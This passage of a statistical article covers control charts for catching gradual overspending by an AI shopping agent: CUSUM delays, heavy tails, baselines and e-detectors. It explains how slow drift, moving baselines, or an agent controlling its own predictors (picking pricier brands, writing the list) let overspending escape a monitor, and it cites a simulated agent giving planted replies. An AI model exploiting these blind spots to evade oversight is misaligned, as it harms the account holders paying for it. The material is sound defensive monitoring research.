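| $0.30 | 7,350 | $2,200 | $2,390 |

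As the shift shrinks from $60, the loss at first rises because the detection delay grows faster than the shift shrinks. With a CUSUM tuned for each shift, the loss peaks at about $4,600, at an upward shift of about $2 per purchase. A shift of that size is 5% of the agent's average purchase and takes about 2,330 purchases to detect, or around four years at the consumer's 47 payments a month.

For shifts below $2 per purchase, the loss before an alarm falls as the shift shrinks, because the delay can't grow much further. An alarm will come after about 10,000 purchases even if nothing has changed, and the wait for a tiny shift is not much shorter. At $0.30 per purchase, about three-quarters of the alarms would have come anyway. The loss stops growing after the alarm only if whoever investigates it finds the shift, which is doubtful because a rise of 30 cents is hard to find even for someone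 looking for it.

The peak follows a simple rule. Maximising δ × delay in Siegmund's formulas puts the largest average loss at about

0.77 × standard deviation × √ARL0

For the agent, the largest loss is 0.77 × $60 × 100, or about $4,600. Making false alarms four times rarer doubles this loss, and halving the scatter of purchases halves it.

The fourth column shows the drawback of using one chart for every shift. For large shifts, the loss hardly falls below $2,500, because the sum has to rise 38.9 standard deviations, or about $2,300, before it signals.

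How rare false alarms should be depends partly on cost. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay choose CUSUM settings with a cost model that Thomas Lorenzen and Lonnie Vance published in 1986. The model adds up the costs of running off target, searching for a nonexistent fault, finding and fixing a real one, and taking measurements. A simplified version for the agent needs only two of these costs. Suppose that a $6 shift happens once in 10,000 purchases and that checking a false alarm takes an hour, worth $50.

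With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 purchases, the household spends about $50 on false alarms for each shift and loses $3,630 before detecting it. An interval of about 740 purchases minimizes the total cost. False alarms then cost $675 per shift, but the delay falls to about 208 purchases and the loss to about $1,250, roughly halving the total. If each false alarm costs $500, perhaps because a company suspends the agent while it investigates, the best interval is about 4,900 purchases.

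## What heavy tails, seasons and dependence do to detection

A CUSUM takes about 605 purchases to detect the illustrative agent's $6 rise if amounts are normally distributed and each purchase is independent of the one before. Real spending breaks both assumptions. Some departures cause false alarms, others slow detection, and a few make the shift easier to detect.

### How payment amounts spread

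*Power Law of Customers' Expenditures in Convenience Stores* (2008) analyses 9,750 receipts from the summer of 2006. The lower 90%, those under 900 yen, fit a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the amounts are normally distributed. The top 10% follow a power law, in which the share of receipts above an amount x is proportional to x^−2.5, so doubling the amount divides that share by 5.7. In a normal distribution, the share of values more than six standard deviations above the mean is less than a millionth of the share more than three above it.

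With an exponent of 2.5, the standard deviation exists but is hard to estimate. Halving the error in the estimated variance takes 32 times as much data, instead of the usual four. *Pareto law of the expenditure of a person in convenience stores* (2007) fits an exponent of 2 to spending per trip. At exactly 2, the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation calculated from the data tends to grow as purchases come in, and δ has no fixed value.

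These receipts come from many customers, so they don't show how much one person's purchases vary. A single spender's records also can't settle the shape of the tail. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) compares several distributions on bitcoin amounts. In its latest data, the lognormal fits the large amounts better than a power law by only 0.0009 log-likelihood units per observation. At that rate, it would take more than 5,000 large payments to accumulate a difference of five units. A household's monitor therefore has to work whether the tail is lognormal or a power law.

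### Payments made by software

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured payments over x402, a protocol that lets software use digital dollars to pay for data, computing and other online services. Over the 280 days to June 2026, it counted 136.7 million payments by 491,587 payers on the Base blockchain. These totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents per payment.

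Hardly any payer is close to that average. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one party has everything, was 0.987 for the number of payments per payer and 0.989 for their value. The mean was 278 payments per payer, but 73% of payers were active on only one day. In a single campaign in November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments, a fifth of the total, almost entirely to themselves.

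85% of the payments were circular or went between linked wallets. Services with higher payment counts place higher in public rankings, and inflating the count costs almost nothing because the companies that relay the payments cover the network fees.

| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular | 21% | 54% | $0.82 |
| Between linked wallets | 64% | 17% | $0.09 |
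| All others | 15% | 29% | $0.63 |

If the circular payments stopped, the pooled average would fall from 32 cents to 19 even if no other payer changed its behaviour. An alarm on that average would mostly detect campaigns starting and stopping, so a useful baseline has to describe one spender, or at least one kind of spender.

The standard deviation has a similar problem. Ling and colleagues also counted all 140 million transfers that used the same authorisation method, including those outside x402. Transfers above $1,000 made up 0.04% of the total but carried 89% of the value. The average transfer is 62 cents without them and $5.50 with them. These large transfers average about $12,000 each, so the standard deviation of all transfers is at least $241. A 15% rise in the average is therefore a shift of at most δ = 0.0034. A planned test with the error rates used earlier would need more than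 500,000 transfers to detect it.

Some automated payments have the opposite pattern. On the Solana blockchain, five fixed amounts made up 93% of x402 payments. If a service charges a fixed price, even a small price rise is obvious from the first payment at the new price, and any gradual growth in spending must come from more frequent payments.

The x402 data are weak evidence of how genuine shopping agents spend. Ling and colleagues could trace only about $188,000 of the $44.1 million to a named service outside the payer's own group of wallets. They put the upper limit for genuine payments at $20.3 million.

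### False alarms from skewed amounts

Skew raises the false-alarm rate of a threshold alarm much more than that of a slow CUSUM. Suppose the agent's purchase amounts follow a gamma distribution, a standard skewed model for positive amounts, with the same mean of $40 and standard deviation of $60. A threshold alarm set at $263 would then give a false alarm once in 78 purchases, instead of once in 10,000 under the normal model. For the CUSUM tuned to the $6 rise, an approximation like Siegmund's gives a false-alarm interval of about 7,700 purchases instead of 10,000. The CUSUM is less affected because it signals only after its sum has climbed 38.9 standard deviations. That usually takes many purchases, and adding them up evens out the skew.

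A power-law tail causes more false alarms in the CUSUM. Suppose a tenth of the agent's purchases exceed $90, and above that the share exceeding any amount falls as that amount to the power −2.5. The mean and standard deviation can still be $40 and $60, but about one purchase in 6,600 is large enough to raise the sum halfway to the alarm threshold, and about one in 36,000 triggers the alarm by itself.

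Published test results differ on how much the data's distribution affects detection, mainly because the tests use different charts and distributions. *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) finds that for CUSUM and EWMA charts designed for large shifts, skew, heavy tails or a higher variance can easily double or halve the false-alarm interval. The change can also go in an unexpected direction, as in simulations for *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009), where a conventional CUSUM had far too long a false-alarm interval on right-skewed data. Such a chart is probably slow to detect real shifts as well.

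Two recent studies found smaller effects, but their results don't apply to the agent, whose standard deviation is one and a half times its mean. In *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026), lognormal data changed the false-alarm interval by only 0.5%. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports that symmetric heavy tails had almost no effect, but that mixing in 10% contaminated data shortened an interval of 30 samples to about 26. Both studies averaged observations in groups of five, and in the EWMA test the standard deviation was at most a fifth of the mean, which makes a lognormal distribution nearly normal.

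### Logarithms, caps and ranks

One remedy is to transform each amount before charting it. The next table assumes that the agent's amounts follow a lognormal distribution with the usual mean and standard deviation, and that every price rises by 15%. The delays come from Siegmund's approximation with a false-alarm interval of 10,000 purchases.

| What the chart uses | Evidence per purchase | Delay | What it can miss |
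| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars | 0.0050 | 605 | Small shifts, if a few large purchases inflate the standard deviation |
| Logarithm of the amount | 0.0083 | 420 | Rises confined to large purchases |
| Dollars, with a cap at $200 | 0.0067 | 490 | Rises in purchases already above $200 |
| Above or below the old median | 0.0052 | 585 | Any rise that doesn't cross the median |

A 15% rise in every price adds 0.14 to the logarithm of every purchase amount. The standard deviation of the log amounts is 1.09, so taking logs raises δ from 0.1 to 0.129. But the average logarithm doesn't measure money. Suppose one order in ten goes from $150 to $210 and the rest stay the same. Average spending still rises by $6, but the average logarithm rises by only 0.034. Even a log chart tuned for that change would take about 2,500 purchases to detect it. The log chart can also raise an alarm when many $2 purchases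 become $4 purchases, which hardly affects the budget.

Capping (winsorising) counts every purchase above $200 as $200. This reduces the standard deviation from $60 to $42 but the shift only from $6 to $4.85, so the shift is easier to detect. Purchases above the cap are 2% of the total by number but 17% by value, and if all of them doubled in price, the capped chart would not change. A separate limit for single large purchases, or a monthly check of the uncapped total, would catch some of these changes.

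A rank method compares each purchase with a set of earlier ones and ignores how far apart they are. The simplest version counts only purchases above the old median, whose share rises from 50% to 55% in this example. This count provides about as much evidence as the dollar amounts did under the normal model. Its false-alarm interval doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, as long as the median is right and the purchases are independent. Full ranks recover about 95% of the evidence in the logarithms. But rank methods can miss growth in the largest orders, because an order that goes from $300 to $3,000 barely changes rank.

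*Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019) describes a general trade-off in which a chart that reacts less to outliers gives fewer false alarms but is also less sensitive to real changes. For spending, where a few large purchases may account for much of the money, it seems safest to run a chart of transformed amounts alongside one in dollars.

### Counting purchases

An agent can also overspend by buying more often. A chart of amounts can't detect this because each purchase looks the same as before. Under a Poisson model, in which purchases arrive independently at a steady average rate, a rise in frequency by a factor r provides this much evidence per purchase:

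ln(r) − 1 + 1/r

For a 15% rise in purchase frequency, this is 0.1398 − 0.1304, or 0.0093, nearly twice the 0.005 from a 15% rise in amounts. The detection delay falls from 605 purchases to roughly 380. Frequency is easier to monitor because the gaps between Poisson purchases have a standard deviation equal to their mean, whereas the agent's amounts have a standard deviation 1.5 times their mean.

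Some buyers are less regular than the Poisson model assumes. If the agent buys in bursts and its counts have twice the Poisson variance, the counts provide half as much evidence and lose their advantage over amounts. A script that buys at exact intervals is more regular than the model assumes, so even a small change in its frequency is obvious almost immediately.

A chart of monthly or weekly totals responds to changes in both amount and frequency, but less efficiently. The standard deviation of a month's total is $600 for exactly 100 purchases, but about $720 when the number of purchases varies around an average of 100. The table shows the evidence per purchase for three ways to spend 15% more.

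| Source of the extra spending | Chart of amounts | Chart of frequency | Chart of totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases 15% larger | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| Purchases 15% more frequent | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.0030 |
| Both up by 7.2% | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0032 |

Separate charts work better if only one thing changes, and they show which one. If both change a little, the evidence in each chart is weak, and a chart of the total works better. Separate charts can also signal when nothing is wrong with the budget. For example, if an agent switches from weekly to fortnightly grocery orders, its larger baskets will trigger the amount chart even if it spends the same overall.

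Ling and colleagues found that the number of active x402 payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791 from October to December 2025, while payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. Someone who looked only at total payments would have seen growth and might have assumed that more people were using the system.

### Weekly and seasonal patterns

Many people spend more at weekends and before holidays. A CUSUM with a single baseline treats a busy season as a shift. Suppose the agent's average purchase rises to $52 for 150 purchases before Christmas, which is 0.2 standard deviations above the baseline. With an allowance of 0.05, the sum gains an average of 0.15 per purchase, or 22.5 over the season, which is more than half the alarm threshold.

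The usual adjustment gives each part of the cycle its own baseline:

z = (amount − usual average for that day or season) / usual standard deviation for that day or season

Weekly patterns are fairly easy to estimate because a year contains 52 of each weekday. Yearly patterns are much harder to estimate because one year of records contains only one December, with no other to show whether it was typical. If the agent had already begun to overspend by then, the adjustment would treat the excess as seasonal and hide it again the following December.

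Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids estimating a seasonal pattern, but the difference between two equally variable months has twice the variance of a single month, which halves the evidence of a shift. The shift also disappears from the comparison after 12 months, when both months include it.

If the seasons change only the level of spending and not the shape of its distribution, one transformation works all year. *Power Law of Customers' Expenditures in Convenience Stores* gives some support for this over the week, finding the same exponent of 2.5 on every day and also across stores and customers' ages.

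The time of day can matter for automated payments too. Ling and colleagues measured each payer's daily rhythm on a scale where 0 means a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services but only 0.08 for wallets that made circular payments. If the rhythm follows a smooth wave, a value of 0.79 means the rate varies between 0.21 and 1.79 times its average. Monitoring hourly counts without adjusting for this rhythm would cause false alarms nearly every day. Each payer needs a separate adjustment, because the total from payers in different time zones can be flat even if each payer has a strong rhythm.

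### Dependence between purchases

Seasonal adjustment doesn't remove all dependence. A house move or a visit from relatives can raise several purchases in a row. In the simplest model, each purchase's deviation from the mean carries over a fraction φ of the previous deviation. Neighbouring purchases then have a correlation of φ, purchases two apart have a correlation of φ², and so on. For a long series, these correlations multiply the variance of the average by

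1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

At φ = 0.3, the factor is 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86. The planned test that needed 618 independent purchases now needs about 1,150.

Without an adjustment for this dependence, the CUSUM's detection delay hardly changes, but false alarms become much more frequent. With the agent's usual settings and φ = 0.3, the interval between false alarms falls from 10,000 purchases to roughly 2,000. Restoring the original interval requires raising the decision limit from 38.9 to about 63, which lengthens the delay from 605 purchases to about 920. Bourazas's figures, given earlier, show a similar effect for a chart tuned to larger shifts.

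*The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) instead fixes the false-alarm interval at 200 samples and calculates the detection delay for a chart that monitors the ratio of two quantities. In one setting, with five observations per sample, a 10% rise takes 11 samples to detect at φ = 0.1 and 48 at φ = 0.7. Averaging five observations removes much less of the variation when they tend to be high or low together.

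Another remedy is to chart prediction errors, which statisticians call pre-whitening. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* applies it to data from an aluminium smelter. Pre-whitening corrects the false-alarm interval but doesn't recover the lost evidence. After the $6 rise, the previous purchase is also higher on average, so the prediction rises by 0.3 × $6 = $1.80 and the error by only $4.20. The errors also vary slightly less than the amounts, and the resulting shift is δ = 0.073. The delay is about 920 purchases, the same as with the higher limit.

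### E-detectors

All of these corrections require a model of ordinary spending, and if that model is wrong, so is the calculated average time between false alarms. An e-detector, which Shin and colleagues build from bets against the baseline, guarantees a minimum for that average under much weaker assumptions.

The first step is to turn each purchase into the payoff of a bet that the average has risen. For a purchase of x dollars and a baseline mean of m, Ram and Ramdas use the factor

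L = 1 + λ(x/m − 1)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gambler's money at stake. With m = $40 and λ = 1/15, this becomes 1 + (x − 40)/600. A $100 purchase multiplies the gambler's money by 1.10 and a $10 purchase multiplies it by 0.95. If the average purchase is $40 or less, the average factor is at most 1, whatever the distribution of amounts.

The second step is to stake a new dollar before every purchase, since the shift could begin at any time, and add up all the bets:

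M = L × (previous M + 1)

After each of the six purchases in the EWMA example ($25, $90, $15, $130, $30 and $70), M is 0.98, 2.14, 3.01, 4.61, 5.52 and 6.84, respectively. The gambler has staked $6 and is 84 cents ahead, which is very weak evidence of a rise.

The alarm sounds when M reaches the desired false-alarm interval, such as 10,000. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a betting factor in place of the likelihood ratio, and the same argument proves that the average wait for a false alarm is at least that many purchases.

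The proof doesn't require purchases to be independent or to follow the same distribution. Shin and colleagues applied the detector to the game results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose scores varied more in some seasons than in others. They assumed only that the margin in any game was at most 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was −1 or lower. With a guaranteed interval of 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

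But the guarantee requires that the expected amount of the next purchase, given everything that has happened so far, never exceed m, and spending can easily violate this condition. With φ = 0.3, the expected amount after a $100 purchase is $58. A busy season also violates the condition. Setting m high enough to cover such periods makes small shifts at other times harder to detect. Alternatively, m can vary, provided that each value is set before the purchase and is at least the true expected amount. Seasonal adjustment and models of dependence are therefore still useful for setting m, but the guarantee no longer holds if they set it too low.

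### What the guarantee costs

An e-detector with the right stake takes about 685 purchases on average to detect the $6 rise, 13% more than CUSUM, based on the same kind of approximation as Siegmund's formula. After the shift, the gambler's log wealth grows by about 0.005 per purchase, which is also the evidence per purchase available to CUSUM under the normal model. Spreading the bets over several stakes to allow for an unknown shift size adds to the delay, as averaging several Shiryaev–Roberts procedures does.

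Shin and colleagues also describe a CUSUM version, which uses the most successful bet instead of the sum of all the bets. The same limit of 10,000 is valid for it but can be very conservative. For the agent, that limit would make the actual interval between false alarms about two million purchases and the detection delay about 1,640. Shin and colleagues recommend the version that sums the bets unless reliable information about the baseline allows a lower limit.

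Ram and Ramdas proved that a mixture of such bets is asymptotically optimal for amounts between zero and a fixed cap. The evidence per purchase in their bound is the highest average ln(L) that any stake achieves after the shift. That average depends on how widely the amounts vary but not on the cap.

The cap affects how much evidence can be guaranteed before seeing the data. Ram and Ramdas show that the evidence per purchase is at least 2Δ², where Δ is the rise in the mean divided by the cap. With a $1,000 cap, the $6 rise gives Δ = 0.006 and a minimum of 0.000072 per purchase. Dividing ln(10,000) by this minimum gives about 128,000 purchases, compared with 1,842 at the agent's evidence of 0.005 per purchase. The minimum is so much lower because it also covers spending that varies much more than the agent's.

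Without an upper limit on amounts, no method can guarantee a detection delay. The average could rise by $6 because one purchase in a million now costs $6 million more, and no method could detect that before such a purchase happened. The false-alarm guarantee for increases doesn't need an upper limit, because the factor L can't become negative as long as amounts are never below zero. Refunds are below zero, so they need their own limit. A guarantee for decreases does need an upper limit, because purchases that appear to average $34 could still have a true average of $40 if a very rare, very expensive purchase hasn't happened yet.

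If a card has a hard limit of $1,000, that limit is the cap. Shin and colleagues list alternatives for data without a cap, such as a known bound on the variance, and methods that tolerate a small share of arbitrarily corrupted data.

### When neither distribution is known

These e-detectors still need a limit on the baseline mean. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes that requirement. Its detector calculates the value of the bets against every distribution that might have produced the whole stream without a change, and signals only when the lowest of these values exceeds a threshold. A signal therefore means that no single unchanging distribution fits the data well.

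In the simulations, normal data shifted after 500 observations, and the guaranteed false-alarm interval was 1,000 observations. At δ = 1, the new method's average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 13.8 for Lorden's simple rule and 28.5 for an earlier method that also works without a known baseline. At δ = 2, the average delay was 5.2 observations for the new method and 6.3 for the earlier one.

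For bounded data, the method adapts to the amount of variation without needing it specified in advance. Saha and Ramdas tested this with an average that rose from a known 0.3 to 0.5 and a false-alarm interval of 100,000 observations. The median detection delay was 153 observations when the values after the shift were each either 0 or 1, and 27 when they were each either 0.45 or 0.55.

They also studied the stricter guarantee that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. If that chance is at most α and the shift comes after T purchases, the probability of ever detecting it is at most

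(T × D + ln 2) / ln(1/α)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the old distribution from the new one. For the agent's $6 rise, D is 0.005. With α = 1% and a shift after 100 purchases, the probability is at most 26%, however long the monitoring continues. After 500 purchases, the limit is 69%. If a new agent starts to overspend within its first few weeks, there may be too little earlier spending to show that its higher average isn't normal.

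## Setting a baseline when legitimate spending also changes

A CUSUM takes 605 purchases to detect the illustrative agent's $6 rise if its baseline mean is exactly $40. In practice, someone has to estimate that mean from past purchases. A perfect estimate would still go out of date, because prices rise and households change what they buy.

### Estimation error

The mean of m independent purchases has a standard error of σ/√m. The table uses Siegmund's formula to show how an estimated mean that is one standard error too low or too high affects the CUSUM tuned for this shift. The intended false-alarm interval is 10,000 purchases.

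| Purchases in the baseline | Standard error | False-alarm interval, mean too low | Delay, mean too low | False-alarm interval, mean too high | Delay, mean too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $6.00 | 605 | 245 | 3.7 million | 10,000 |
| 400 | $3.00 | 1,610 | 350 | 151,000 | 1,610 |
| 1,000 | $1.90 | 2,800 | 416 | 51,000 | 1,040 |
| 10,000 | $0.60 | 6,400 | 530 | 16,200 | 702 |

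About a third of estimates of the mean are off by more than one standard error. With a baseline of 100 purchases, one standard error is $6, as large as the shift. If the estimated mean is $6 too high, the shifted spending looks normal, and the chart takes 10,000 purchases to detect the rise. A baseline of 10,000 purchases would mostly solve the problem, but this agent needs more than eight years to make that many.

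Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimating a chart's parameters can make false alarms substantially more frequent and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. Both can happen on one two-sided chart, because an estimated mean that is too low causes false alarms about increases and slows the detection of decreases. The same team later showed how to approximate CUSUM's run lengths with an estimated baseline, in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2004).

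The recommended amount of baseline data has grown. In 1993 Charles Quesenberry recommended about 300 individual observations for a Shewhart chart. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) considers that far too few, because it makes the chart behave well on average over all possible baseline samples, but each user has only one. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (Saleh, Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2016) calls the amounts needed for CUSUM charts "impractically large".

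*The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) reports how much the false-alarm interval varied among simulated CUSUM charts with an intended interval of 370 groups of five measurements. With 200 groups in the baseline, the interval averaged 257 groups and was 106 or less for a tenth of the charts. With 2,000 groups, it averaged 347 and was below 299 for only a tenth of the charts.

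The average interval between false alarms can be misleading on its own. With only five groups in the baseline, a Shewhart chart averaged 1,434 groups between false alarms, which looks much safer than the intended 370. But a few charts with very wide limits pulled that average up, and for a tenth of the charts the interval was 33 groups or less. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns about early false alarms.

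Errors in the estimated mean affect charts for small shifts most, according to Does and colleagues. In the comparison by Zwetsloot and Woodall described earlier, Shewhart's chart varied most, but mainly because of errors in the estimated standard deviation. Those errors can also be serious for CUSUM. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites an example in which using an estimated variance made the true false-alarm interval differ from the intended one by two orders of magnitude.

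Few users can collect enough data, so many statisticians now adjust the limit instead. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) does this by drawing new samples at random from the baseline data. Each new sample gives a slightly different mean and standard deviation, which indicates how far off the original estimates could be. The user then picks a limit high enough to give the desired false-alarm interval with, say, 90% probability.

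Saleh and colleagues found that this slows detection relatively little, but the slowdown is greater for a shift as small as the agent's. With a baseline of 1,000 purchases, guaranteeing the 10,000-purchase interval between false alarms with 90% probability roughly doubles the detection delay, to about 1,200 purchases, even with the best choice of allowance.

### Self-starting charts

In 1987 Douglas Hawkins proposed a CUSUM that needs no separate reference period. As Lombard and Hawkins (2019) explain in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, this self-starting chart compares each new purchase with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, and then includes it in both. The early estimates are rough, so the chart uses an adjusted deviation:

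U = Φ⁻¹(F(T × √((n − 1)/n)))

Here T is the distance of the nth purchase from the mean of the earlier purchases, measured in standard deviations of those purchases. F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ converts the resulting probability to the normal scale.

The first four purchases in the EWMA example were $25, $90, $15 and $130. The fourth is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean of the first three, but three purchases give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so U is only 1.26. If the amounts follow a normal distribution and nothing changes, the U values behave like independent readings from a known baseline, and the usual CUSUM limits give exactly the intended false-alarm interval.

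Self-starting charts work poorly if the shift comes early, because the shifted purchases soon make up much of the baseline. Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, simulated two-sided charts with a false-alarm interval of 370 readings. These are the average delays for k = 0.25:

| Ordinary readings before the shift | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
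| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 289 | 140 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 208 | 36 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 91 | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 46 | 10.9 | 4.8 |

By Siegmund's formula, a CUSUM with a known baseline would take about 29 readings on average to detect a shift of δ = 0.5. The self-starting chart is still much slower than that when the shift comes after 100 ordinary readings.

For the agent, the chart takes much longer to become useful. If the shift comes after τ ordinary purchases, the apparent shift is only δτ/(τ + j) after j shifted ones. Suppose the $6 rise begins after 500 purchases. After another 500, the running mean is $43 and the apparent rise is $3, which the allowance cancels. By then the sum has gained about 10 on average, far less than the limit of 38.9, and it tends to fall from there. The average gain reaches the limit only if at least about 2,000 ordinary purchases come before the shift.

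Prior information helps somewhat. After 10 ordinary readings, a Bayesian version of the chart took 310 readings to detect a shift of 0.5, or 266 if it started with information worth four extra readings. In that simulation the extra information was centred on the true values, which a household can't assume about its own.

Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that a self-starting chart's false-alarm interval still depends on its first few readings, so some users will be unlucky. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires new opening readings after every alarm, so good and bad starts average out over many runs. They are right about the average, but a household whose false alarms are years apart may have only one or two starts, so the objection still matters for spending. Lombard and Hawkins also note that the exact result holds only for normally distributed data, and suggest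 rank-based charts for other data.

### Delayed updates

A more cautious method updates the baseline only when recent data look ordinary. A rule that Capizzi and Masarotto proposed in 2020 adds up the squared standardised deviations since the last update. It updates the baseline when

sum of squared deviations < 1.5d − 50

where d is the number of readings since then. An ordinary reading adds about 1 to the sum on average, so the first update comes after about 100 readings. A shift of δ raises the average to 1 + δ², which postpones the update.

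Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, found that this protection is weak for small shifts. At δ = 0.5, the first update comes after about 200 readings, and more than 60% of the simulated Shewhart charts updated before they signalled. By the same formula, the agent's $6 rise delays the first update only from 100 purchases to 102.

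Updating the baseline can still be worthwhile if the original is very short. With 50 baseline readings, updating often sped up detection even when the new readings contained a small shift, because the extra data allowed tighter limits. With 500 or more, it often slowed detection.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A self-starting chart keeps all earlier purchases in its baseline, so it adapts more and more slowly. A moving baseline drops old purchases as new ones come in, usually by averaging over a fixed-length window.

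*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and moving baselines on simulated AI agents. Five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answered 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time. At each step, every agent put five questions to another agent and stored the replies, so news of the changes could spread. Helm and colleagues measured how the agents' answers differed over time, condensed this into one number per step and charted it. The agents changed their behaviour for legitimate reasons, although the behaviour did not involve spending.

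The fixed chart took its mean and standard deviation from steps 100 to 300. The charted number then drifted below the mean, and the chart signalled repeatedly, although the agents were only keeping up with new answers. The moving chart used the latest 200 steps, and the number stayed mostly within its limits. When one agent abruptly began giving a planted reply to many questions, the moving chart signalled several times in a row. However, it can miss change that is slow relative to the window.

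A moving chart also stops detecting a lasting step if nobody acts on it in time. Helm and colleagues prove that, if the shift changes only the mean, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate once the window contains only shifted values. The chart divides the difference between the latest value and the window's mean by the window's standard deviation, and adding the same amount to every value changes neither the difference nor the standard deviation.

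Suppose the agent's baseline is the average of its latest 200 purchases. Just after the $6 rise, a new purchase averages $6 above the baseline. After 100 purchases, the baseline has risen to $43 and the gap is $3. After 200, the baseline is $46 and the gap is zero.

Using CUSUM doesn't prevent this, because the baseline absorbs the shift whatever statistic the chart uses. The sum gains from the shift only while the window is filling with purchases made after it. If the allowance is half the shift, the average gain is at most δw/8 for a shift of δ and a window of w purchases. For the agent, a window of 200 purchases gives an average gain of at most 2.5, against a limit of 38.9. Reaching the limit on average would take a window of about 3,100 purchases, or two and a half years of shopping.

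A CUSUM with a fixed baseline can keep climbing for as long as the shift lasts, but it also accumulates legitimate changes in spending. If prices rise by 3% a year, the agent's average purchase passes the chart's dividing line of $43 after about two and a half years, and inflation alone produces the whole $6 rise in less than five years.

### Can any monitor do both?

Helm and colleagues want a monitor to detect unwanted drift without raising extra alarms when behaviour changes for legitimate reasons. They prove that a moving baseline fails to detect unwanted drift, while a fixed baseline raises the extra alarms. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitoring procedure can achieve both aims against every adversary.

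For the part they prove, Helm and colleagues assume that ordinary values are independent and come from a single distribution, though they acknowledge that this was not true of their own simulation. They also assume, rather than derive, how strongly an agent's behaviour affects the charted number.

Two of the theorem's claims also need qualifying. The first is that a fixed chart has an alarm probability close to 1 for any legitimate shift larger than the control limit. This holds only over repeated steps, because at a single step a shift of 3.1 standard deviations crosses a limit of 3 only 54% of the time. The second is that a moving baseline ignores a sudden legitimate change. The change can still cause alarms until the window has filled with data from after it.

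Suppose the average purchase rises by $6 in two households, in one because grocery prices have gone up and in the other because the agent has started to choose more expensive brands. If the amounts have the same distribution in both households, a monitor that uses only amounts has the same chance of raising an alarm in both, so it can't ignore the first rise and reliably detect the second.

Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even for monitors that can see an agent's reasoning, tool calls or memory, but they call this an open question. For spending, useful extra information might include what the agent had to buy, what shops were charging and which changes the account holder had approved.

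### Charting spending against the work

Managers have long compared costs with the amount of work. *A Regression Control Chart for Costs* (Mansfield and Wein, 1958) used a multiple regression equation to set up a cost chart for a freight yard. *The Regression Control Chart* (Mandel, 1969) combined regression with control charts to monitor working hours when the workload varied. The expected level on such a chart rises and falls with the workload. Hospitals make a similar adjustment when they compare surgeons whose patients are not equally ill.

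For the agent, the charted value would be

z = (amount − predicted amount) / standard deviation of the prediction errors

One way to predict spending is to multiply the quantities on the household's shopping list by current shop prices. If eggs become more expensive or the household plans a party, the prediction rises with the spending and the chart stays level.

Good predictions also reduce the scatter. If the list and prices explain 75% of the variance in purchase amounts, the standard deviation of the errors is $30 instead of $60. The $6 rise is then a shift of δ = 0.2, and the delay falls from 605 purchases to about 217 at the same false-alarm interval.

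A predicted baseline works only if its predictors don't depend on the agent's own choices. If the prediction uses the prices the agent actually paid, it will rise when the agent picks more expensive brands, and the overspending won't show on the chart. If the agent writes the shopping list, unnecessary orders will look like legitimate ones. A list from the household and prices from an independent source avoid both problems, though they take more effort to maintain.

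The regression also has to be estimated from the reference period, so its predictions contain estimation error. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of $30, the estimate for a product category with only 25 purchases in that period has a standard error of about $6. If the agent later buys mostly from that category, the estimation error could look like the shift the chart is meant to detect. Gandy and Kvaløy's adjustment also works for charts based on regression models, so it can allow for this uncertainty.

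### Approved resets

Some legitimate changes, such as a decision to buy organic food, are hard to predict from a list. Another option is to keep the baseline fixed until the account holder approves a change, and record the date and reason.

The 2019 simulations by Huberts and colleagues support this indirectly. After an initial baseline of 200 groups, each of the next 1,800 groups had a 1% chance of starting a shift of half a standard deviation, which lasted until the next alarm. The charts kept updating their baselines throughout. When the user could identify the cause of each alarm and remove the shifted data, CUSUM ended with an average of 344 groups between false alarms, nearly the same as with a large, clean baseline. Otherwise, the average was 226. With larger and more frequent shifts, EWMA's average was 343 groups when the user could identify causes and only 44 otherwise.

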